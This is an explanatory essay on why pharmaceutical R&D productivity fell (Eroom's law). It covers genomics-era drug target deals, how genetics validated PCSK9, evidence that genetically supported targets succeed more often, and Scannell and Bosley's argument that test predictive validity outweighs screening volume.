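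The second, albiglutide, is a diabetes drug based on GLP-1, a hormone that physiologists had described in the 1980s. GSK stopped selling the drug in 2018. The third, darapladib, blocks Lp-PLA2, an enzyme found in fatty deposits in the arteries. Darapladib failed to prevent heart attacks in two Phase III trials with almost 29,000 patients in total.

Millennium Pharmaceuticals, in Massachusetts, made a larger deal with the German company Bayer in September 1998. Millennium was to supply 225 drug targets in five years for up to $465 million, or about $2 million per target. Welch reported in BioWorld that the average genomics deal was worth $39 million. An analyst told her that any company without genomics would become "a dinosaur and functionally extinct". Steven Holtzman, Millennium's chief business officer, said the company had shown that "you don't have to focus on a drug."

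Millennium kept to the schedule. Two years into the deal, one of its directors told Willett that the company was identifying and validating about 100 targets a year. By September 2001 it had found more than 140, Young reports, and six projects had reached the stage of improving a lead compound. The partners had dropped osteoporosis and liver fibrosis. BioCentury's *Millennium, Bayer update, expand deal* (2001) reports a Bayer spokesman's promise that the first compound, for cancer, would enter trials by the end of that year.

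Few drug candidates came of it. In *Millennium Makes Its Case as a Drug Developer*, Ratner reports sceptics' complaint that none of the hundreds of targets Millennium had delivered to its partners had led to a drug candidate. Presumably the cancer compound had been dropped or the sceptics did not count it.

Millennium's most important drug was Velcade, which the FDA approved in 2003 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It blocks the proteasome, the cell's machinery for breaking down unwanted proteins. Chemists at a small company co-founded by the Harvard biologist Alfred Goldberg designed it in the mid-1990s. LeukoSite bought that company, and Millennium bought LeukoSite in 1999. The essay *When Innovation Becomes Narrative* (2026) concludes that Velcade "had nothing to do with" Millennium's genomics platform. The platform did help pay for it, though, because Millennium bought LeukoSite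 with its own shares while enthusiasm for genomics kept their price high, according to *Biotech Past*, a short history of the industry.

### The forecast that costs would rise

In 2001 the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the consultancy McKinsey published "The Fruits of Genomics", a study that predicted several bad years and warned in its subtitle of "indigestion" in drug pipelines. Joe Dougherty, the senior Lehman analyst, told Osborne that a growing share of companies' targets were new and that the methods for validating them were not yet reliable. Mistakes about these targets would show up in Phase II trials, "where you find out that you didn't quite understand the biology," he said. Failures and costs would therefore rise until about 2005.

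The study found that scientists knew less about drugs from genomics than about ordinary ones. An ordinary drug in trials had more than 100 scientific publications about it, compared with 12 for a drug from genomics, according to *Biotech Past*.

The Boston Consulting Group made the opposite forecast the same year. It put the cost of a new drug at $880 million and estimated that genomics could save up to $300 million and two years (*Boston Consulting Group Quantifies Benefits of Genomic Technologies for Streamlined Drug Discovery* (2001)). A month later it added that genetics might cut the cost by more than half, though it listed many obstacles, according to Drug Discovery Online (2001). The two forecasts differed less than their headlines suggested, because Boston Consulting attributed 75% of the cost of a drug to failures, so its best case also required companies to choose better targets.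 Unlike Lehman and McKinsey, it expected the new tools to help them do so soon.

Drug development costs rose. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Drug development costs hit $1.7 billion* (2003) reports a $1.7 billion estimate by the consultancy Bain, 55% above Bain's figure for the late 1990s. Bain's total includes launch costs, so it is not comparable with the $880 million, but the increase is informative. The Office of Health Economics, a British research group, found that the cost per medicine rose from $199 million in the 1970s to $1.9 billion in the 2000s, according to CenterWatch's *OHE releases new study on pharmaceutical R&D costs*. John Arrowsmith, who analysed industry data for Thomson Reuters, reported in 2011 that the Phase II success rate had fallen from 28% in 2006–07 to 18% in 2008–09.

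Lehman and McKinsey were too optimistic about the recovery. Dougherty expected things to improve in 2005, but the FDA approved only 18 new molecular entities that year, and the number of new drugs per dollar of R&D spending kept falling until about 2010.

The forecast may also have been right partly for the wrong reason. The Office of Health Economics attributed the falling success rates to companies taking on harder diseases, such as Alzheimer's. Pettersson, Beever and Arnold, in *Pharma R&D*, found a lower percentage of novel targets in pipelines than in 2000. If novelty had been the main cause of failure, this decline should have raised success rates, unless drugs from the boom years were still in trials.

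Mark Vincent, a spokesman for the Connecticut genomics company CuraGen, told Osborne at the time that the study ignored the growing power of computers to sort through targets, and that CuraGen would have a drug in trials within 18 months. CuraGen did reach the clinic, but its leading drug, a growth factor its scientists had found by searching gene sequences, failed in Phase II in 2007. Drews, by then at the investment bank Bear Stearns, wrote in *Strategic trends in the drug industry* (2003) that the promise of genomics "has not yet been fulfilled".

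### What a gene sequence leaves out

A gene's sequence gives the order of the amino acids in its protein. By comparing that order with those of known proteins, a biologist can often guess what type of protein it is, for example an enzyme that cuts other proteins. But the biologist cannot tell from the sequence what the protein does in the body, whether it contributes to a disease, or whether a patient would be better off with more of it or less.

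Companies filled the gap with quick experiments. They often measured which genes were more active in diseased tissue than in healthy tissue, but greater activity can be a result of the disease instead of its cause. These experiments were attractive because scientists could run them on 100 targets a year. When Millennium and Bayer called a target validated, they meant it had passed tests like these, in cells or at best in animals.

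The gene now called *PCSK9* shows how little researchers can learn from a sequence. Seidah (2021), in *The PCSK9 discovery, an inactive protease with varied functions in hypercholesterolemia*, recounts how his laboratory in Montreal searched for new members of a family of protein-cutting enzymes and found one. Two companies already had parts of its sequence in patents. Eli Lilly had listed it under a code number, and Millennium had named it for its increased activity when nerve cells die. Neither patent connected it with cholesterol, yet drugs that block PCSK9 are now among the most powerful treatments for high cholesterol.

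PCSK9's resemblance to other protein-cutting enzymes would also have misled anyone designing a drug. Chemists know how to block such enzymes, as the makers of the HIV drugs had done. But PCSK9 no longer cuts anything once it leaves the cell that made it, so blocking its cutting site would have been useless.

### How families and carriers validated PCSK9

The evidence that PCSK9 mattered came from families with dangerously high levels of LDL, the cholesterol that clogs arteries. French geneticists were studying these families in 1999. The two genes known to cause the condition were normal in them, and by tracking which stretches of DNA the affected relatives shared, the geneticists narrowed the search to one region of chromosome 1. Seidah's group noticed that PCSK9, its new gene, lay in that region and that the liver, which controls cholesterol, made a great deal of the protein. The two teams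 sequenced the gene in the families, found mutations that raised LDL, and published the results in June 2003.

Researchers then found that PCSK9 attaches to the receptors that liver cells use to remove LDL from the blood, and causes the cells to break those receptors down. A person with an overactive version of PCSK9 therefore has too few receptors and too much LDL. Blocking PCSK9 should leave more receptors and lower LDL.

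Nature had already tried it. In 2005 Helen Hobbs, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues in Dallas reported that some people carry a broken copy of *PCSK9*, and that their LDL is about 40% lower than other people's. The next question was whether they had fewer heart attacks. The researchers turned to a long-running study that had followed volunteers for 15 years. Among Black participants, 9.7% of those with two working copies developed coronary heart disease, according to *Proprotein Convertase Subtilisin/Kexin Type 9*, a review of the research. At that rate, the 85 carriers of a broken copy should have had

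0.097 × 85 ≈ 8 cases

and they had one. With so few cases the estimate is rough. After adjusting for age and sex, the carriers' risk was 89% lower, but the data were compatible with anything from 19% to 98%. Better evidence came from white participants with a milder mutation. Their LDL was 15% lower and their risk about half, according to *Common Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Clinical Cardiology and Dietary Intervention*, a 2026 review. Doctors also found a few people with no working copy at all, who had extremely low LDL and seemed healthy.

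Geneticists call this kind of reasoning Mendelian randomization. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene by chance, much as patients in a trial get a drug or a placebo by chance. Carriers and non-carriers should therefore be alike, on average, in diet, smoking and income, so a difference in their disease rates probably comes from the gene. The comparison can still mislead if the variant affects the disease in some other way or is more common in a population whose disease rate differs for other reasons.

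By the time companies began testing PCSK9 drugs in people, they knew that the protein affected the disease, that they should block it, and that living without it for decades did no obvious harm. A company usually learns the first two facts in Phase II and may not learn the third until years after approval. The FDA approved the first PCSK9 drugs, two antibodies, in 2015, twelve years after the French paper.

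Drugs that block PCSK9 lower LDL by about 60% and reduce heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 15% in patients who already take statins, the standard cholesterol pills (*The discovery of PCSK9 as a pivotal point*, 2025). That is far less than the benefit to carriers of protective PCSK9 variants, even though the drugs lower LDL more. Carriers have low LDL from birth, before deposits form in their arteries, whereas patients in the main trial already had diseased arteries and took the drug for about two years. Genetics correctly predicted that the drugs would work but was a poor guide to how much a late, short treatment would achieve.

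The same method leads to the opposite conclusion about darapladib, the heart drug from the Human Genome Sciences alliance. People with more of its target enzyme in their blood have more heart attacks, which was the reason to block it. But some people in East Asia inherit a variant that switches the enzyme off, and in a study of tens of thousands of Chinese adults, carriers had as much heart disease as everyone else. The enzyme probably accompanies the disease without causing it. The Chinese study came out after the trials had failed, but smaller genetic studies had already suggested the same thing.

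### Do targets with genetic support succeed more often?

A single success may be luck, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* (2023) calls PCSK9 an outlier. In 2015, Matthew Nelson, then at GSK, and his colleagues looked for a general pattern by matching drug targets to genes that geneticists had linked to the same disease or a closely related trait. They found such links for 2.0% of the drug mechanisms in laboratory testing and 8.2% of those behind approved drugs. The share would rise like this if programmes with genetic support failed less often, and they estimated that this support doubled the chance of success in trials.

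King, Davis and Degner (2019) retested the claim with newer data in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* and confirmed it. Genetic support helped most when the variant changed the protein itself.

Nelson then took part in a larger study. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, took 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease from Citeline's database of drug programmes since 2000. They compared these with 81,939 pairs of a gene and a trait from genetic research, and counted a programme as supported if its target matched the gene and its disease closely resembled the trait. This was the case for 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%. They then calculated

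relative success = (share of supported programmes that succeed) ÷ (share of unsupported programmes that succeed)

Drug programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to market as those without it. Genetic support made the most difference in Phases II and III, which test whether a drug benefits patients, and the least in Phase I.

The genetic evidence in these studies comes from two main sources. One is families with a disease caused by a single faulty gene, such as cystic fibrosis. The other is the genome-wide association study. Researchers compare hundreds of thousands of common DNA variants in people with and without a disease, and look for variants that are commoner in the patients. Because they run the equivalent of about a million independent tests, they accept a variant only if chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 20 million tests:

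0.05 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000005

Most of the variants that pass lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Each may affect any of several nearby genes, so researchers use software to decide which is most likely. The evidence is more useful when they are more certain of the gene. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* (2024) compared several ways of linking variants to genes, and the table shows its results alongside those of Minikel and colleagues.

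| Genetic evidence for the target | Times as likely to succeed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any inherited variant | 2.6 | Minikel and colleagues |
| Single-gene disease | 3.7 | Minikel and colleagues |
| Mutation in tumours (cancer drugs only) | 2.3 | Minikel and colleagues |
| Variant that probably damages the protein | 2.8 | *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences* |
| Variant linked only to the activity or amount of a gene's products | 1.6 | *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences* |

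These figures may overstate what a company would gain by choosing targets this way. In most cases the genetic link was found after the company had started its programme, so the studies show that genetics could have identified the successful targets in hindsight. According to the 2023 review of Mendelian randomization, nobody yet knows how large the benefit is when companies use genetics to choose targets. The figures are also partly circular, because the software that matches variants to genes was trained on cases where the right gene was known, sometimes because a drug that acts on it works. This circularity cannot explain the ratio of 3.7 for single-gene diseases, which does not depend on the software.

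### Why single-gene diseases benefit most

Minikel and colleagues found no relation between the size of a common variant's effect and the success of drugs aimed at the gene it affects. A variant may barely alter a gene's activity, while a drug can shut the protein down. Statins are the standard example, because common variants in the gene for their target change cholesterol only slightly. Single-gene diseases have an advantage because there is little doubt about which gene causes them, not because the gene has a large effect.

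Relative success was above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases, several of which have well-understood inherited forms. It was lower where drugs mostly relieve symptoms. Genetic studies identify the causes of an illness, but a painkiller or an antidepressant can work without acting on the cause. Of the 450 targets with at least one marketed drug, 42 account for 39% of all approved uses, and many of those uses are for symptoms such as pain and inflammation.

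The contrast is sharpest in the share of genes that have led to a drug, which Minikel and colleagues calculated for type 2 diabetes. Single-gene forms of diabetes involve 19 genes, and four of them (21%) are targets of marketed drugs. Association studies have linked another 862 genes to the disease, and only three of those (0.35%) are targets of marketed drugs. A gene from a single-gene form was about 60 times as likely to have led to a drug. Many of the association results are recent, so the gap should narrow, but a company that picked at random from the 862 would still nearly always choose a poor target.

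This is compatible with the 2.6, which comes from comparing drugs that companies had already taken into trials, after their scientists had found other reasons to believe in the target. Genetic support helps to choose among those drugs, but it does not make every gene on a list of 862 a good target, which is roughly what people expected of the genome in 2001.

### How much of the upturn after 2010 does genetics explain?

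Approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, and better targets would be a satisfying explanation. The Century of Biology cites genetic evidence as a clear case of a new technology raising success rates. But few programmes have any. Minikel and colleagues found support for 4.8% of the target–disease pairs now in trials and 4.2% of those that companies had abandoned, a difference that could be due to chance. If supported programmes succeed 2.6 times as often as the rest, and s is the share with support, the average success rate is proportional to 1 + 1.6s:

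at 4.2%: 1 + 1.6 × 0.042 = 1.067
at 4.8%: 1 + 1.6 × 0.048 = 1.077

The increase is about 1%, which is negligible next to a doubling.

That calculation leaves out mutations that arise in tumours, which are the basis for many recent cancer drugs, and drugs for rare inherited diseases that companies would never have attempted without knowing the gene. These drugs have certainly added approvals, but nobody has measured how many.

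Drug development is also too slow for a large effect to be likely yet. Programmes that began with a genetic discovery took an average of 13 years to reach their first trial and 21 to reach approval. Scientists identified the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, for example, and ivacaftor, which treats the disease, was approved in 2012. Genome-wide association studies became common only around 2007 and produced most of their results in the past decade. If the old delays persist, the first large group of drugs that began with these studies will arrive in the late 2020s and the 2030s. Companies have taken only 1.1% of genetically supported gene-disease pairs into trials, though many of the others involve proteins that no existing type of drug can reach.

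King, Davis and Degner quote an estimate of what a deliberate shift would save. If companies raised the share of supported projects from 15% to 50%, and support doubled the chance of success, the direct research cost per approved drug would fall by 22%, give or take 13 points. (The 15% is higher than Minikel's figure, probably because such counts depend on how closely the genetic trait must match the disease.) A simple version of the calculation gives nearly the same answer:

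(1 + 0.15) ÷ (1 + 0.50) = 0.77, a fall of 23%

Minikel estimates that drug programmes with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. If every programme had that support, instead of one in twenty, the overall success rate would rise about 2.4-fold. If the cost per drug fell in proportion, that would reverse a little more than one of the nearly seven halvings since 1950 in the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted research dollar.

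## Why did productivity fall while the tools improved?

The 2012 paper that named Eroom's law proposed four causes: new drugs must improve on a growing stock of cheap, effective ones; regulators demand more evidence than they used to; companies spent too freely; and the industry overestimated what brute-force laboratory methods could achieve. Other researchers blame a shortage of easy discoveries, the end of quick experiments on patients, unreliable published biology, more expensive trials, or company mergers.

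According to Scannell, the cause of the decline must be large enough and must keep getting worse. A one-time change lowers the number of drugs per dollar only once, and no change can explain a decline that came before it. The table assumes that the number of drugs per dollar halved exactly every nine years from 1950 to 2010.

| Change | Year | Fall already complete | Fall still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
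| US law requires proof that drugs work | 1962 | 2.5-fold | 40-fold |
| US law makes it easy to sell cheap copies | 1984 | 14-fold | 7-fold |
| Companies adopt target-based discovery | about 1985 | 15-fold | 7-fold |
| Large companies begin a wave of mergers | about 1989 | 20-fold | 5-fold |

### Competing with old drugs

Scannell and his co-authors called their first cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. As Scientific American retells it, songwriters would struggle if every new song had to be better than the Beatles, the whole Beatles catalogue were free and nobody got bored with it. Drug companies are in that position because their new drugs compete with generics, the copies that rivals can sell once a patent expires, often at about 10% of the original price. In the United States, the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let rivals sell generics by proving that a copy was equivalent, without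 repeating the original trials. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% now, according to Scannell.

A company with a new blood-pressure pill must therefore persuade insurers to pay for it when a good one costs very little. Proving a small improvement takes a big trial. For a standard comparison of two treatments,

patients per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference between treatments)²

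Suppose an old pill lowers blood pressure by 10 points more than a placebo does, and patients' responses have a standard deviation of 10 points. A trial needs about 16 patients per group to show that effect. If a new pill lowers blood pressure by 12 points more than a placebo, it beats the old pill by only 2 points, and a trial needs about 400 patients per group to show the difference. The FDA doesn't usually require a new drug to beat an old one, but insurers have little reason to pay ten times the price for a drug that only matches it.

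Many companies leave a field when generic competition grows. Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014), in *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, followed early-stage drug projects and generic sales in the US market from 1998 to 2010. Where generic competition rose by 10%, the number of new projects in the same therapeutic area fell by 6 to 7%. Their statistical methods allowed for the possibility that research was already declining in those areas and generics filled the gap.

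Scannell argues that finding good drugs for some diseases pushes research towards those where the established methods have kept failing. Companies found nearly all antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, which then gave them more reason to work on Alzheimer's disease and advanced cancers.

Branstetter and his co-authors do not believe that generics caused the fall in productivity. The total number of early-stage projects rose over the period they studied, and the companies with the most productive research were the least likely to cut back, so the cuts fell mostly on weaker programmes. But they counted projects rather than successes, so they could not test whether the research moved to harder diseases.

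Current success rates suggest that a shift toward harder diseases explains only part of the fall in productivity. In Chancellor's data, drugs for blood diseases are about four times as likely as cancer drugs to win approval, so moving all research from blood diseases to cancer would account for two of the nearly seven halvings in productivity. The true effect could be larger, because the easiest fields of 1960 may have been much easier than any that remain.

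Unrestricted competition from generics also began only in 1984, although older drugs were already a problem before then, because a good drug raises the standard for its successors even while it is under patent. The stock of old drugs has kept growing since 2010, so this cause alone would lead us to expect a continuing decline. It fits the upturn only if companies moved to diseases with no old drugs to beat. Some did, by working on rare diseases. Branstetter and his colleagues also found a shift towards biologics, which faced no US generic versions until 2015.

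### What regulators required

Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. The 1962 amendments made companies wait for approval. Companies also had to prove a drug's benefit with controlled trials, notify the agency before testing a drug in people and obtain patients' consent. According to the 2012 paper, the rules tighten after each scandal and rarely loosen afterwards. Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename the "cautious regulator" problem, because regulators probably reflect what society expects of them.

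The best evidence on how much the 1962 law mattered comes from a comparison with Britain, which did not require proof of benefit until 1971. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas reported that new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States between 1960–61 and 1966–70, and about threefold in Britain. If the American ratio would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, the law cut it in half. The comparison may understate the effect, since British companies also wanted to sell drugs in America and Britain tightened its own safety checks after thalidomide.

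Later, the rules alternately tightened and loosened. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the typical review time fell from about two years to about one. Approvals peaked in 1996 and then declined, while spending continued to rise. In 2012 Congress created a faster route for drugs with striking early results, but this doesn't explain why approvals began to recover, because the first drug to use the route won approval in November 2013, when the number of approvals was already rising.

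### Experiments on patients

In the 1950s, doctors could try a new compound on patients within months. The Swiss company Geigy gave one to the psychiatrist Roland Kuhn, who hoped it would treat schizophrenia. It did not, but he noticed that it helped people with severe depression. He published the finding in 1957, and Geigy soon sold the compound as imipramine, one of the first antidepressants. Historians have since found that Kuhn tested dozens of substances on patients at his hospital, often without telling them.

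James Le Fanu, a British doctor, argued in *The Rise and Fall of Modern Medicine* (1999) that such bedside work produced much of the golden age of medicine after the Second World War. David Horrobin, a medical researcher who also ran drug companies, complained in 2003 that laboratory science had since become a closed world with little contact with real disease. Scannell and Bosley (2016) likewise argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that doctors tested few compounds, often in badly designed trials, but tested them in humans, the right species. Doctors who notice unexpected effects in their patients are still a major source of new uses for drugs, although they can observe only about a thousand approved molecules.

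This account probably explains some of the early fall, but the experiments had mostly ended by the 1970s, and the ratio kept halving for more than thirty years after that. The account also relies on remembered successes. Nobody has counted the compounds that doctors of the 1950s tried without success or the patients they harmed. It doesn't predict the upturn either, though companies have brought back a little of the old method by enrolling consenting patients in Phase I.

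### Spending because others were winning

From the 1960s to about 2000, drug research was so profitable that companies had little reason to ask whether each extra dollar was useful. Managers responded to competition by adding staff, and a big budget was a mark of status. A few huge successes kept other companies investing. *Cancer medicines* quotes Scannell's remark in 2020 that, as long as some companies are winning, it is very hard for the others to walk away. He sees the same gold rush in cancer research today, where many drug candidates are aimed at a limited set of targets.

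The flat number of approvals gives some support to the idea that waste caused the fall in productivity. But for waste to explain the whole fall, by 2010 companies would have had to be wasting 99 of every 100 dollars, and any company that stopped could have far outperformed its rivals.

A milder version is more convincing. If a successful drug is worth more, companies will pay more to find one, and will keep starting less promising projects until the next one barely repays its cost. The number of drugs per dollar then falls even if companies make sensible decisions and the science is as good as ever. This fits the forty years in which returns stayed high while the cost of each drug rose steeply. It also predicts that spending should have slowed once returns fell to ordinary levels after 2000. Spending did slow, which would help the number of drugs per dollar level off, but this doesn't explain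 why approvals doubled.

### Too much faith in the laboratory

The fourth cause in the 2012 paper is the "basic research–brute force bias", the habit of overestimating how much molecular biology and mass screening improve a compound's chances of success in people. Scannell told Lubroth that the pharmacologist James Black worked differently in the 1960s and 1970s. Black's team tested heart drugs on pieces of beating guinea-pig heart. When he turned to stomach ulcers, the chemists tested some compounds in live animals, where they could measure acid production, side effects and how the body handled the drug at the same time. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but it showed more about each one than the target-based screens of the 1990s, which at first measured little besides binding.

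The evidence for the bias is that clinical success rates barely changed for decades while the tools improved enormously. But a useless method makes research less productive only if it displaces a better one or costs a great deal, and the Novartis count of new drugs showed that target-based discovery was not useless. Target-based discovery also became common only after the ratio had fallen about fifteenfold, so the bias might explain at most part of the last sevenfold fall. The bias could also fit the upturn, because companies have moved towards diseases with a single genetic cause, which suit single-target methods.

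### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists suspect that the fall in research productivity is not specific to drugs. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore halved about every ten years, close to the nine years of Eroom's law. Chip makers did not face the stricter FDA rules that followed thalidomide, so those rules cannot explain the decline in chips. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews similar findings from other fields. The comparison is loose, since it measures chips by percentage improvement and drugs by number, but a general cause would act steadily, which would fit the steady decline in drug productivity.

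An earlier version of the study also measured medical research by its effect on health. Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by multiplying the share of deaths a disease causes, the years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in the death rate. They then divided that figure by the number of scientific papers on the disease and, separately, by the number of clinical trials.

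| Disease | Period | Fall in years saved per paper | Fall in years saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 8.2-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.3-fold | 25.3-fold |

The last column shows the most dramatic change but is the least reliable, because it rests on the PubMed trial counts that Durvasula and colleagues criticised. They also found that the number of articles summarising other research had grown a great deal, which casts some doubt on the middle column. Cancer research as a whole was nearly as productive per paper in 2006 as in 1975. In both cancer categories, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so whatever was being used up was not used up steadily.

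Other economists dispute that ideas are scarcer. Teresa Fort and colleagues tracked the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research was rising, according to Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026). Firms' growth, after allowing for the growth in their patents, had declined. This distinction matters a lot for drugs because a company can patent a compound long before anyone knows whether it helps patients, so patents can multiply without any increase in medicines. Scannell thinks this is what happened, and that ideas for treating Alzheimer's disease are easy to propose but very hard to sort into good and bad.

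Scannell and Bosley argue that the "low-hanging fruit" explanation, which holds that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, is circular. People who offer it seldom say what the fruit is, and they judge how hard the remaining discoveries are by how hard drug discovery has become. The explanation also makes today's researchers look better by assuming that earlier discoveries were easy.

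One proposed explanation is that researchers have used up the good disease models, meaning tests in cells or animals that reliably predict what a drug will do in patients. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure were good models. They led researchers to drugs that worked, and once those drugs became generics, nobody needed the models any more. The diseases that remain are those with bad models, which researchers keep using because they have nothing better. Mathematically, a small loss in a test's reliability can cancel a huge gain in its speed.

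This explanation fits the pattern best. The problem it describes worsens over time, because each success removes a good model. It also connects the growth of generics to the disappointing results of faster screening, and implies that productivity should rise where models improve. Scannell and Bosley attribute the rise in approvals from about 2012 to rare diseases and certain cancers, in which a genetic test can match patients to a laboratory model of their illness. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in the development records of more than 50,000 projects. Recent successes increasingly had new mechanisms and served small groups of patients.

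But no one has measured how reliable disease models were in 1950, 1980 and 2010, and Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates are educated guesses. If the only evidence that models have become less reliable is that drugs keep failing, Scannell and Bosley's argument is as circular as the one they criticise.

### Biology that other laboratories cannot repeat

Companies choose many of their targets from academic papers, but they often can't reproduce the published results. In 2011 Florian Prinz and two colleagues at Bayer reviewed 67 of the company's projects, mostly in cancer, and found that Bayer's own experiments fully agreed with the published results in only 20 to 25% of them. In almost two-thirds, the disagreement delayed the project considerably or ended it. A year later Glenn Begley, who had led cancer research at Amgen, and Lee Ellis reported that Amgen's scientists had tried to confirm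 the findings of 53 landmark papers and succeeded with six.

Neither company named the papers, so outsiders could not check whether its scientists had repeated the experiments properly. In 2021, a public replication project supported the general conclusion. It repeated 50 experiments from 23 cancer papers and found effects typically 85% smaller than in the originals.

These results explain a lot of wasted laboratory work, but they are weak evidence about what caused the decline. Nobody ran such checks in the 1950s, so nobody knows whether the literature was better then. Bayer and Amgen also caught the errors early, before they had cost much. Even a reproducible result can mislead if the effect occurs in mice but not in people. Scannell and Bosley suspect that poor reproducibility partly results from the loss of good models, because a bad model gives a weaker signal and leaves more room for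 chance and wishful thinking. There is also no evidence of a sudden improvement in reproducibility around 2010 that might explain the upturn.

### Dearer trials and bigger companies

The economist William Baumol explained why services grow more expensive in a productive economy. Factories raise wages as their workers produce more, and hospitals have to match those wages even if a nurse cares for no more patients than before. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* applies this idea to health care. The idea also applies to clinical trials, which depend on the same doctors and nurses.

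If wages rise by 2% a year after inflation and trial staff become no more efficient, the cost of treating a trial patient grows by

1.02^60 = 3.3 times in sixty years

That is steady and accounts for almost two halvings. For a hundredfold change, each approved drug would also have to require about thirty times as many patients, counting those in failed trials. Tougher rules and better competing drugs both raise the number of patients needed, so several moderate causes could multiply into a very large effect. But trial costs stayed roughly level from 2000 to 2018 in Sertkaya's data, and the ratio kept falling for the first ten of those years.

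Mergers are a weaker explanation. After Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000 for its cholesterol drug Lipitor, it closed the Michigan laboratory that had discovered the drug. Such closures interrupt projects and leave fewer teams pursuing independent ideas. However, the merger wave came after most of the fall, thousands of small biotechnology firms were founded during it, and big companies kept merging after 2010 while approvals rose.

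### Did the tools fail, or did other forces outweigh them?

Tougher competition from generics and stricter regulation could have lowered the number of drugs per dollar even if the tools helped, so the ratio alone is not enough to determine whether they did.

It is a poor detector of cheaper discovery in particular. Eroom's law concerns cash spending, failures included, and non-clinical work makes up 27% of that in Sertkaya's model. If new tools had made all of it free, the number of drugs per dollar would have risen by

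1 ÷ (1 − 0.27) = 1.37 times

and at the historical pace, the decline would have cancelled this gain in about four years. The early share may have been larger in the 1980s, but even at one-half the gain would have lasted only nine years. Combinatorial chemistry could have cut the cost of making compounds as much as its promoters hoped and still have barely affected the trend.

A tool that selected better drugs should raise the success rate in trials. Most candidates have failed throughout the record since 1963, which is evidence against any large improvement in selection, unless the diseases being targeted became harder to treat at about the same rate. To test that possibility, researchers would have to track success rates within one disease for decades, and compare diseases that have many good generics with diseases that have none.

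The earlier cases suggest that the answer differs by tool. Structure-based design gave Agouron molecules that bound their targets in both HIV and cancer, so the tool worked even where the drugs failed. Screens are meant to find leads, but GSK's antibacterial screens seldom produced one, and neither competing drugs nor strict regulators can explain that.

Nearly every large company had these tools, so the best available comparison is a company that changed how it chose projects. After reviewing its failures, AstraZeneca ran fewer projects from about 2011 and required better evidence about the target and the patients before going ahead. It reported that the share of its candidates that got through Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–10 to 19% in 2012–16. But the company was assessing its own changes, and 4% was so low that some improvement was likely anyway.

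## How can a less reliable test cancel out a thousandfold gain in speed?

AstraZeneca's main changes were to run fewer projects and judge each one better. Scannell and Jim Bosley, who builds mathematical models of disease, made a general case for that trade in *When Quality Beats Quantity*.

Their argument rests on predictive validity, or how closely a test's ranking of compounds matches the ranking that testing them all in patients would give. They measure it as a correlation coefficient, r. Suppose researchers gave the same 1,000 compounds to mice with a disease and to patients, then plotted one set of results against the other. If the points lay on a rising straight line, r would be 1 and the mouse results would predict the patient results perfectly. If the points formed a shapeless cloud, r would be 0 and choosing compounds by their results in mice would be no better than choosing at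 random.

A test can be repeatable, giving the same answer every time, and still have low predictive validity, meaning that its results are a poor guide to what happens in patients. Repeating a mouse test averages out chance errors, but not errors caused by the differences between mice and people.

### The best of a thousand and the best of a million

A simplified version of the argument, which is not Scannell and Bosley's own model, takes one line of algebra. Assume that test scores and true effects in patients both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. A compound with a score of s then has an expected true effect of r × s. If a company tests N compounds and picks the one with the highest score,

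expected true effect of the pick = r × (expected highest score among N compounds)

The expected highest score is 3.24 for 1,000 compounds and 4.86 for a million. One company uses a test with an r of 0.6 on 1,000 compounds, and another uses a test with an r of 0.4 on a million:

0.6 × 3.24 = 1.94
0.4 × 4.86 = 1.94

The second company does a thousand times as much testing and ends up with an equally good compound.

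| Compounds tested | Expected highest score | Expected true effect, r = 0.4 | Expected true effect, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.75 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.94 | 2.92 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of compounds tested raises the highest score by only about half a standard deviation, and by a little less each time, because extreme values are rare on a bell curve. Going from 100,000 compounds to a million raises it by 11%, and a fall in r from 0.50 to 0.45 cancels that gain.

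### The full model

A company cares less about the average quality of its picks than about whether a pick is good enough to become a medicine. Scannell and Bosley therefore used two thresholds. The company takes a compound forward if its test score passes the first. The compound succeeds if its usefulness in patients passes the second, which stands for the demands of regulators and the competition from existing drugs. They then calculated

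share of picks that are good = P(score and usefulness both pass) ÷ P(score passes)

where P is the probability for a compound chosen at random. In this model, testing more compounds and being stricter are the same thing. To take forward only compounds in the top thousandth, a company has to test about 1,000 for each one it picks.

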